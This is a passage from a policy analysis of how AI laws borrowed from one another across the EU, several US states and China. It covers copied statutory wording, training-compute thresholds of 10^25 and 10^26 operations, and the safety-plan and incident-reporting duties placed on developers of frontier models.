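- Risk management: a company's programme must be an "iterative process planned and run throughout the entire life cycle" of a high-risk system, with regular, systematic review and updates. Article 9 of the Act has nearly the same sentence.
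- Exceptions: a system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has completed, detects departures from earlier decision-making patterns, or does preparatory work for an assessment. Article 6 has the same four exceptions in the same order.
- General-purpose models: both texts define these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can fit into a variety of other systems. Both exclude models still in research or development.
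- Marks on generated content: technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust, and reliable", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. Article 50 sets the same four standards and makes the same three allowances.
- Training data: developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a detailed summary of the content they trained on, as in Article 53.

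Two legislatures working separately would not produce these sentences, so this is borrowing. The Article 9 sentence also helps to date the borrowing. EU legislators added "planned" and "review" after the Commission's 2021 proposal, and Colorado's bill has both words, so its drafters must have used a late version of the Act or something copied from one.

Colorado's legislators removed much of this within a month. The law Polis signed has no duties for general-purpose models and does not require machine-readable marks. It keeps two of the four exceptions and a clumsy version of the Article 9 sentence, which now states the requirement for regular and systematic review twice. The signed text appears in capitals in *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), a copy on which BSA, a software trade association, marked the changes it wanted.

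### Connecticut's earlier bill

Much of the European wording reached Colorado through Connecticut. Senator James Maroney's Connecticut bill, *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024), dates from 21 February, seven weeks before Rodriguez's. It already contained the EU definition of a general-purpose model, which became public when the agreed text of the AI Act leaked in January. Colorado's bill repeats Connecticut's list of ten kinds of important decision in the same order, as well as its start date of 1 July 2025 and its 90-day deadline for reporting discrimination.

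Some of the EU wording in Colorado's text did not come from Connecticut's February text, which has none of the four exceptions in its definition of a high-risk system and lacks the Article 9 sentence in its rule on risk programmes. Someone therefore went back to the EU text between February and April, either in Colorado or while revising the Connecticut bill.

Maroney and Rodriguez, who knew each other from working on their states' privacy laws, formed a working group on AI. By late 2023 the group met every two weeks and included about 100 lawmakers and staff from almost 30 states, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. It later grew to more than 200 members from at least 45 states, as reported in Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Maroney wanted the states to align their definitions so that companies could comply more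 easily. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, supported the work.

EU officials who knew the Act gave the group of lawmakers several presentations. Miller also interviewed Gerard de Graaf, the EU's envoy to Silicon Valley, whose job included promoting EU technology policy. De Graaf was advising California's lawmakers on three bills that, by his estimate, would together cover about 80 per cent of what the AI Act regulates. None of the three became law. De Graaf offered advice and made no threat about market access, so his work was persuasion rather than diplomatic pressure. He also called the relationship "a two-way street", which would make it mutual learning, but Miller reports no example of the EU taking a rule from an American state.

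Galton's problem also applies to the bills in Colorado, Connecticut and Virginia. They are closer to one decision to follow Europe than to three independent decisions, because a network of lawmakers shared the ideas.

### Comparing the enacted law with the AI Act

The law Colorado enacted resembles the EU's AI Act less than the bill did. The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), shares the term "high-risk" with the Act, but most of its main provisions have a closer source than the Act.

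| Point | AI Act | Colorado's 2024 law | Closest source for Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Infers from input how to generate outputs; definition also mentions autonomy and adaptiveness | Same core, without autonomy or adaptiveness | OECD definition of 2023 |
| High-risk uses | Eight areas, including biometrics, policing and migration, plus some regulated products | Education, employment, finance, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | State privacy laws |
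| Who has duties | Providers and deployers | Developers and deployers | US industry and a Californian bill |
| Impact assessments | Mainly public bodies, and users of AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, before first use | Most deployers, at least once a year | State privacy laws and US industry |
| Enforcement | National authorities; fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for most breaches | State attorney general, under consumer protection law | State privacy laws |

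Colorado probably took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, which adopted its first one in 2019. The European Parliament moved the AI Act's definition towards the OECD's in June 2023, as the lawyers' network GALA (2023) noted. In November the OECD revised its wording to say that a system "infers" how to generate outputs, and the final Act uses that version. Colorado's law also uses "infers", so its drafters were working from a text no older than that autumn. The Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in its main definition, while the OECD puts them in a separate sentence. Colorado's definition matches only the OECD's first sentence. Its drafters could have trimmed the EU version to get the same wording, but borrowing from the OECD is the simpler explanation.

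The list of high-risk decisions draws little from the AI Act. Colorado's 2021 privacy law, which Rodriguez also sponsored, already let people opt out of profiling for decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", including those about finance, housing, insurance, education, employment and health care. The 2024 law uses nearly the same phrase and most of the same list. Unlike the AI Act's list, it includes housing and omits policing and migration, where the Act has some of its strictest rules.

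The privacy law draws partly on the GDPR, which gives people rights over automated decisions that have legal effects or "similarly significantly" affect them. The GDPR also allows a single assessment to cover a set of similar operations. State privacy laws changed that wording to "a comparable set", and the 2024 law applies the phrase to AI systems. Some of the European content in Colorado's 2024 law was therefore about eight years old and had come through earlier American laws, which a comparison with the AI Act alone would miss.

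As introduced, the bill also followed the privacy law on enforcement. It gave the attorney general and district attorneys sole power to enforce it, let companies fix violations within 60 days during the first year, and barred private lawsuits. The final version left enforcement to the attorney general alone. Colorado did not adopt the EU's pre-sale assessment, CE mark or public register of individual systems, and it did not ban any uses outright.

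### The word "deployer"

The AI Act and Colorado's law both call an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". The Commission's 2021 proposal called it a "user", and Parliament changed the term in its June 2023 amendments, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) shows beside the original text. Colorado's bill came ten months later, so it appears to have taken this word from the EU too.

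American industry was using the term "deployer" by June 2021, when BSA published *Confronting Bias*, a framework for reducing discrimination by AI. The framework divided responsibility among "AI Developers", "AI Deployers" (organisations that adopt and use AI systems) and "AI End-Users". In January 2023, five months before the European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 331 in California, which gave separate duties to developers and deployers of "automated decision tools". Connecticut's February 2024 bill repeats Bauer-Kahan's definition of an automated decision tool almost word for word, so state legislators were reading one another's bills as well as the EU's.

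But Europeans had used the word "deployer" before BSA did. The EU expert group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 described the roles of developers, deployers and end-users, the same three groups as in BSA's framework. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 also referred to deployers. A report by the European Parliament (2020) that October repeatedly used the phrase "developer, deployer or user". Parliament's 2023 amendment therefore brought back a word that EU institutions had used until the Commission chose another one.

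The word "deployer" is weak evidence of influence in either direction. The states could have arrived at it without Parliament's 2023 text, and Parliament could have done so without the American bills. BSA may have taken its three groups from the EU guidelines, which its members would have known, but "deploy" is a common word in software and the split between making and using a system is obvious. Colorado's choice of "developer" is more useful evidence, because the AI Act uses "provider" and the drafters kept the American term even in passages they otherwise copied from the Act.

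The framework from BSA, an American trade association, had a clearer influence elsewhere. In it, BSA recommended a governance framework with the "policies, processes, and personnel" an organisation will use to "identify, mitigate, and document risks". Colorado's law requires a deployer's programme to include the "principles, processes, and personnel" it uses to "identify, document, and mitigate" risks of discrimination. The next sentence in the same paragraph of the bill is the one from Article 9 of the EU's AI Act. BSA still wanted the law narrowed, and in its December 2024 edits it asked for "high-risk" to cover only systems designed or modified to make important decisions.

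### NIST, ISO and civil rights law

Standards bodies could also be the common source. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after a consultation in which BSA submitted its own framework. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published that December, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, and outside auditors can certify companies against it.

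Colorado's law names both NIST's framework and the ISO standard. A deployer's programme had to be reasonable in light of them or an equivalent, and a company that followed one of them and corrected its own violations had a defence in court. The bill originally named only NIST's framework, and legislators added the ISO standard later. The AI Act names neither, so the two documents help explain how Colorado's law differed from the Act, but they are not the source of the sentences that match.

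The largest difference comes from American civil rights law. Colorado's law required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. American courts have long distinguished treating people differently from applying a neutral rule that harms one group more, and the definition covered both. The definition also exempted private clubs by reference to the Civil Rights Act of 1964. "Reasonable care" is the standard American courts use in negligence cases.

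The AI Act has no general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It requires providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, and other EU laws prohibit discrimination itself. The phrase "algorithmic discrimination" probably came from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which described it as "unjustified different treatment or impacts". Connecticut's February bill uses nearly the same words, and *Lawmakers Review Sweeping AI Bill* (2025), from the state's main business association, CBIA, confirms that a state working group had drawn on the Blueprint. Colorado changed "unjustified" to "unlawful", which tied the duty to existing law.

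### Vetoes, delays and repeal

Connecticut's bill passed the state Senate by 24 votes to 12 in 2024 but stalled in the House. Governor Ned Lamont had threatened to veto it and preferred to work with other states, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Maroney tried again in 2025. R Street, a free-market think tank, told legislators that the new bill was modelled on Colorado's, which it called "a cautionary tale". R Street (2025) does not mention that Colorado's text had largely come from Connecticut. MultiState's *Connecticut's AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* reports that the 2025 bill lost its main duties on developers and deployers. Lamont signed an AI law on 29 May 2026, but *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes it as a set of rules for particular uses.

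Virginia came closer to a law like Colorado's. Its legislature narrowly passed HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act, in February 2025. IAPP (2025) compares the bill's disclosure duties to those in the Colorado and California legislation. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, objecting to "a burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" (Baker Botts, *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill*, 2025). In his veto message, he also put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million and warned that start-ups would suffer most (National Law Review, *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill*, 2025).

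Governor Polis signed Colorado's 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. Revisions proposed soon afterwards would have limited the law to the riskiest systems and shifted the burden from small companies that use AI to the developers, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Attempts to amend the law in the regular 2025 session failed. In a special session that August, legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 because businesses said they could not be ready, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

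Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) also cites a Trump administration order against state AI laws as a complication.

On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repeals the 2024 law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). It makes several changes:

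- It replaces "high-risk" AI with "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).
- It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes.
- It drops the required impact assessments and concentrates on documentation, notice and consumers' rights.

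Legislators therefore removed both the American discrimination duty and the high-risk category, which resembled the EU's. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) compares the new law to California's recent privacy regulations on automated decisions, so Colorado seems to have moved from a partly European model to a Californian one. The Californian model is itself distantly related to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

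### Whether Europe served as a warning

Governments can also learn from each other's mistakes, and American critics had loudly presented the EU's rules as a mistake to avoid. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris six weeks before Youngkin's veto. But the reported reasons for the decisions in Virginia and Colorado are mostly domestic. Youngkin's were cost and growth. In Colorado, critics complained about broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty over how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). R Street's warning to Connecticut was about Colorado, so the clearest evidence of learning from another government's mistakes is among American states.

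One account, Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), lists the EU's agreement to delay its own high-risk rules among the signs of concern about overregulation that led Colorado to set up a committee, whose recommendations became the new law. This is doubtful, because EU negotiators reached that agreement in May 2026, at most two weeks before Polis signed the law and too late to have prompted the committee. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so the committee could have known about the proposal. Evidence that it influenced Colorado would have to come from the committee's papers or legislators' remarks.

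## Computing-power thresholds for large models

Colorado's legislators dropped their duties on general-purpose models within a month, but California and New York have since joined the EU in regulating the largest ones. All three laws identify those models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and the two states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. The technology doesn't dictate either figure, so the choice of threshold may indicate which texts the drafters had read.

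### How to calculate training compute

The calculation multiplies four quantities:

training compute = operations per second per chip × number of chips × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, since chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second and that an efficient project reaches 40 per cent utilisation. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies these laws affect.) On those figures, 5,000 chips running for 29 days, or about 2.5 million seconds, land on the EU's line:

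2 × 10^15 × 5,000 × 2.5 × 10^6 × 0.4 = 10^25

Reaching 10^26 would take 50,000 chips for the same 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, and adding 50% for failed runs, Clark estimated the cost at about $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives a much higher figure of €234 million for 10^25, because it includes buying the chips and other hardware and paying a year's wages, while Clark counts only rent.

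The total also depends on which work counts as training. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model on raw text, 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic training data and 2 × 10^24 to fine-tune the result. The first stage alone is below the EU's threshold, but the three together exceed it, at 1.1 × 10^25. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that a recital of the AI Act counts all three stages, whereas the 2023 US executive order did not explain how to treat fine-tuning. Regulators mostly have to trust the total the developer reports, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Most companies don't publish it, so public counts of models over a threshold rely on outside estimates.

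### Where 10^26 came from

In July 2023, 24 researchers from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft published *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a proposal for regulating "frontier" models, meaning highly capable ones that could endanger public safety. Anderljung, the lead author, had also co-written the 2022 forecast about the Brussels effect. The group wanted a test that developers could apply before training began. One simple option, they wrote, was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, "for example, 10^26 FLOP" (floating-point operations). In a footnote, they put the cost of that much computing at nearly $100 million or more. They made no definite recommendation, and they warned that better algorithms would let later models do more with the same number of operations.

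President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Companies also had to report computing clusters that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. These thresholds were to apply until the commerce secretary set permanent ones.

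The order does not explain the choice of 10^26. The case for a link to the paper rests mainly on the dates and the people. The paper came out three months earlier, and some of its authors worked for companies that were agreeing safety commitments with the White House that same month, so officials could easily have known of it. The matching number adds little. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls it "arbitrary", but a round power of ten is much less distinctive than a figure like 1.3 million users. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the largest well-known model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models would have chosen 10^26. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a drafter who borrowed from the paper or shared a source with it would have chosen the same number half the time, and that a drafter working independently would have chosen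 it one time in three. With the same starting odds as before (20 per cent for borrowing, 10 for a common source and 70 for independent convergence), the match raises the probability of borrowing only from 20 to 26 per cent.

### Why the EU chose 10^25

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no computing-power threshold, and the idea entered the negotiations late. In autumn 2023 Spain, which held the Council presidency, proposed stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported in November that France and Germany were among the governments opposing them.

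Compute was probably under discussion in Brussels before the American order appeared. Google (2023) argued in a lobbying paper dated October 2023 that any extra tier should depend on what models can do, "not compute, user number or training data". Google had reason to know the compute proposal well, because two Google DeepMind employees co-wrote the July paper. It is unlikely to have argued against the measure unless someone in Brussels was considering it.

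Negotiators had alternatives to a compute threshold. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) compares the final Act with a December 2023 proposal by Stanford researchers, which would have identified models by their demonstrated effect on the market. The Act itself lets the Commission consider the number of business users, among other criteria, and presumes wide reach at 10,000. Unlike the compute threshold, that figure has a precedent in EU law, since the Digital Markets Act of 2022 uses 10,000 business users in its test for dominant platforms.

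Several accounts explain how negotiators reached the number. The Future Society, a think tank that wanted strict rules, wrote just before the final talks that the figures under discussion ranged from 10^21 to 10^26. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* repeats the range but cites The Future Society for it, so it is not independent confirmation. According to Chun and colleagues, Parliament reportedly wanted 10^24 and the Commission 10^26, and the two sides settled in the middle. Their source is a 2024 podcast, probably IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*, an interview with Laura Caroli, who was the lead technical negotiator for one of Parliament's two rapporteurs. If so, the account comes from a participant in the talks who represented one side.

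The reported Commission position is the best sign that the American number reached Brussels. Both the July paper and the order had used 10^26 by then, so a Commission official could have taken it from either. The final figure then came out of European negotiations. A leaked negotiating text of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), already contains 10^25 and would let the Commission change it.

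TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time* reported after the deal that Commission officials had picked the 10^25 threshold to capture the frontier models of the day, though negotiators had not discussed whether it would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* likewise explains that the threshold is meant to single out the most advanced models.

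In December 2023, The Future Society's table listed no model above 10^26 and two above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed. The Act's special tier is for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would have implied that no existing model belonged in it. An empty category was acceptable for the American order, which only required reports, and for the July paper, which held that no broadly capable model was yet dangerous enough to need its rules. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023), who cited the table the day after the deal, thought even 10^25 was too high because it covered only GPT-4, possibly Gemini, and one or two others.

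The threshold also has a softer effect in the EU. A model above 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The order gave developers no similar way to avoid its reporting duty. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) supports using compute as a first filter, as the Act does. The Act also has no equivalent of the order's lower threshold for biological models or its rule on clusters.

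The recital on systemic risk in the leaked text is stronger evidence of transatlantic borrowing. It refers to "international approaches", and its list of dangers follows the G7 code of conduct of 30 October 2023 almost phrase by phrase. Both lists include models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The G7 had taken much of its list from the commitments that American companies made at the White House that July. The recital's phrase "unintended issues of control" comes from the Bletchley Declaration. The recital survives in the final Act, so the Act's account of why large models are dangerous is partly American in origin. That account reached Brussels through international texts that the Commission had helped to negotiate. The compute threshold seems to have a similar history. The method came from a mostly British and American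 research community, and Europeans chose their own number.

### California, New York and the order that disappeared

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Like the executive order, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The mention of integers points to the order as the source, because the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. SB 1047 also defined a computing cluster by the order's two other figures, 10^20 operations per second and links of more than 100 gigabits per second. California's drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at all of these details independently, so they almost certainly borrowed them from the federal order.

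Legislators later added a second condition, that the computing must have cost more than $100 million. This other apparent match with the July 2023 paper is weak evidence of a link, because 10^26 operations cost about that much at 2024 prices. The condition would have mattered later, when cheaper chips let more developers pass 10^26 operations without spending $100 million, since the bill would not have covered them.

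Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting among other things that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. An expert group he had convened reported in June 2025 that training compute was a useful measure but worked best alongside others.

Executive Order 14148 had already revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* instead attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed three days later. Shortly before the revocation, the Commerce Department had used the 10^26 threshold again in an export-control rule on the most advanced models. It abandoned that rule in May 2025.

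The threshold of 10^26 operations survived in state legislation. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with that threshold and SB 1047's $100 million condition. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the order's exact phrase to define a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

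| Text | Date | Threshold | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues' paper | July 2023 | 10^26, as an example | None | Research proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | Developer can contest; Commission can add models | In application since August 2025 |
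| SB 1047 | Introduced February 2024 | 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | June 2025 | 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed |
| SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |

California's legislators could have adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25, which began to apply about two months before Newsom signed SB 53. They kept 10^26, which covers far fewer models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10^25 and only two above 10^26. The narrower scope may have appealed to legislators who had watched Newsom veto a broader bill, though the simplest explanation is that Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, reused a definition that companies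 and lawyers already knew.

SB 53 fixed one gap in the order by counting the computing power that a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The AI Act's recital had taken much the same approach a year earlier. Californian drafters may have learned from the EU, but the two texts use different words, and American researchers had also pointed out the gap by then.

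Under Executive Order 14409 of 2026, classified tests of a model's hacking abilities now decide whether it is a "covered frontier model", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This test is closer to what Google asked the EU for in 2023 than to the one in Biden's order.

The older thresholds are covering more models. Stanford CRFM counted eight models above the EU's line in August 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts about 165 above it by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306, and about 81 above 10^26. Not all of them would fall under the laws. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that it had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raised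 the figure to 10^26, the EU's line would match the two states', but the growth in the number of models would be enough to explain the change. Under SB 53, California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, and must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards.

### China's unnumbered thresholds

None of China's binding AI rules sets a compute figure. Two non-binding Chinese texts propose compute thresholds but give no figures either. In the scholars' draft law of March 2024, Zhang and colleagues classify foundation models as "critical AI" if they reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use, and leave that level to be decided later. TC260's first safety framework, published that September, recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold.

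Both texts appeared after the American order and the EU agreement, and Chinese legal scholars were following the AI Act closely, so a foreign source for the idea is plausible. The drafters may also have taken it from the research literature. Neither text uses 10^25 or 10^26, which would have helped to show which foreign rule its drafters had in mind. The texts show only that the drafters thought compute mattered.

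The CAC instead uses the algorithm registry's test of influence over the public to decide which services need a security assessment and an algorithm filing under the 2023 generative AI measures. This test covers different systems than a compute threshold would. A company that builds a popular chatbot on a small model has to file, even if training took a thousandth of the EU's figure. Because the measures cover only services offered to the public, an enormous model kept inside the laboratory doesn't require a filing.

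The numbers in TC260's standards on generative AI mostly concern content. Its February 2024 standard requires companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, and to check that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable. These figures follow from the CAC's interest in the content a model gives the public, which has little to do with how much computing went into the model.

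Chinese regulators may also have had less use for a compute threshold. US export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips since October 2022, and their models have generally used less training compute than the largest American ones, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered few or none of them. TC260's draft grading standard of July 2026 considers what an application can do, so a compute figure could still appear in later guidance on measuring that.

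## Safety plans and incident reports for the most capable models

The EU, California and New York all require developers whose models cross their compute thresholds to write a plan for assessing and preventing catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. China has no such requirements aimed at powerful models, but Chinese companies and laboratories have drawn up voluntary versions. The laws may be similar because legislators copied one another, or because they copied the AI companies, which were writing safety plans before any law required them.

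### Company frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into safety levels and lists the protections the company needs before it trains or releases a model at each level. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promoted the same idea that month. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These plans tie safeguards to test results. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.

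In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned the practice into an international pledge at the AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies also promised to explain their internal governance and how outsiders take part in testing, and to protect "unreleased model weights", the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model.

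Some of the legal work began before the Seoul pledge. EU negotiators agreed in December 2023 that developers of the largest models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, would have required a "safety and security protocol". Neither legislature could have taken the idea of regulating these risks from the summit, although the pledge may have influenced what a safety plan contains.

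### The rules side by side

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the EU's version, the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and others must show this another way. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA database of AI laws, contains the text of the Californian act. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the amended RAISE Act. China's nearest equivalents are an industry pledge from December 2024, a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, and TC260's guidance.

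| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a plan | Signatories with systemic-risk models, in summary and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same | Nobody |
| Risks named | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from CBRN help, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, or a model evading control | The same | Shanghai framework: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and several forms of lost control |
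| Incident deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None for models; 1 to 4 hours for serious cybersecurity incidents |
| Whistleblowers | General EU directive; the code gives non-retaliation as a sign of a healthy culture | A chapter of their own | No special protection | No special protection |
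| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | None for the voluntary texts |

Under the EU code, a company defines tiers of risk and describes the protections each tier requires, much as Anthropic does in its policy. It also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protections and repeats the process. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the company has shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, receives the unredacted plan.

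California relies more on public scrutiny. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan covering ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights, though it may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. The law does not define acceptable risks or adequate protections, but the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own plan. Developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

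The EU code requires reports of some incidents that SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is harmed, a signatory of the code has five days to report the theft, but the state laws count a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a chatbot contributes to the death of one user, a signatory has ten days to report the death. The state laws require a report only if the developer had lost control of the model or the death was part of a much larger catastrophe.

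The EU's deadlines build on earlier European law. The AI Act already set limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for incidents involving high-risk systems, the same three numbers as in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. The code added a five-day limit for security breaches. California's 15-day limit matches one of the EU's, but American drug companies have long had 15 days to report serious unexpected side effects, so the shared number is weak evidence that California copied the EU.

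### The people who wrote them

The Commission asked independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Euronews (2024) reported that about 1,000 people would attend the first online meeting on 30 September 2024. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the day before, and that month he asked three Californian academics and policy experts to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI. So the two groups began work at almost the same time.

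They also shared members. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024), in *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, list 13 chairs and vice-chairs. Four of those 13 had a part in the Californian work, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*:

- Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, vice-chair of the EU group on transparency and copyright, was one of the report's two lead writers.
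- Anka Reuel, also of Stanford and a vice-chair of the EU group on governance, belonged to its writing and editing group.
- Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chaired the EU group on technical safeguards, reviewed the draft.
- Markus Anderljung, another vice-chair of the governance group and lead author of the 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 operations, reviewed it too.

The other lead writer, Scott Singer, studies Chinese AI policy and co-wrote the account of TC260's framework discussed earlier. California's experts therefore had direct access to the EU's drafts and knew China's well. Shared authors don't prove that either text copied the other, because experts who already agree will give similar advice to two governments.

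The November 2024 draft of the European code had a separate measure on protecting whistleblowers and included plans to attach detailed performance indicators to its measures. A second draft followed on 19 December (European Commission, 2025). The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 commitments for the riskiest models and no indicators. The final safety chapter has ten commitments and mentions non-retaliation only in a list of examples. Without the indicators, the code leaves more for companies to define, so it resembles the frameworks they were already using.

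Article 56 of the AI Act requires the code to take account of international approaches. The final chapter cites this article when it introduces its four named risks, but does not name the approaches. The closest match to the four risks is OpenAI's framework of December 2023, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The EU's "harmful manipulation" is a broader version of persuasion, and its "loss of control" is a broader version of model autonomy.

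OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, and SB 53, signed that September, does not name manipulation. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, two months after the EU code used the phrase. Google had signed the code, so this may be a small de facto Brussels effect, though Google DeepMind's researchers had been studying manipulation for some time.

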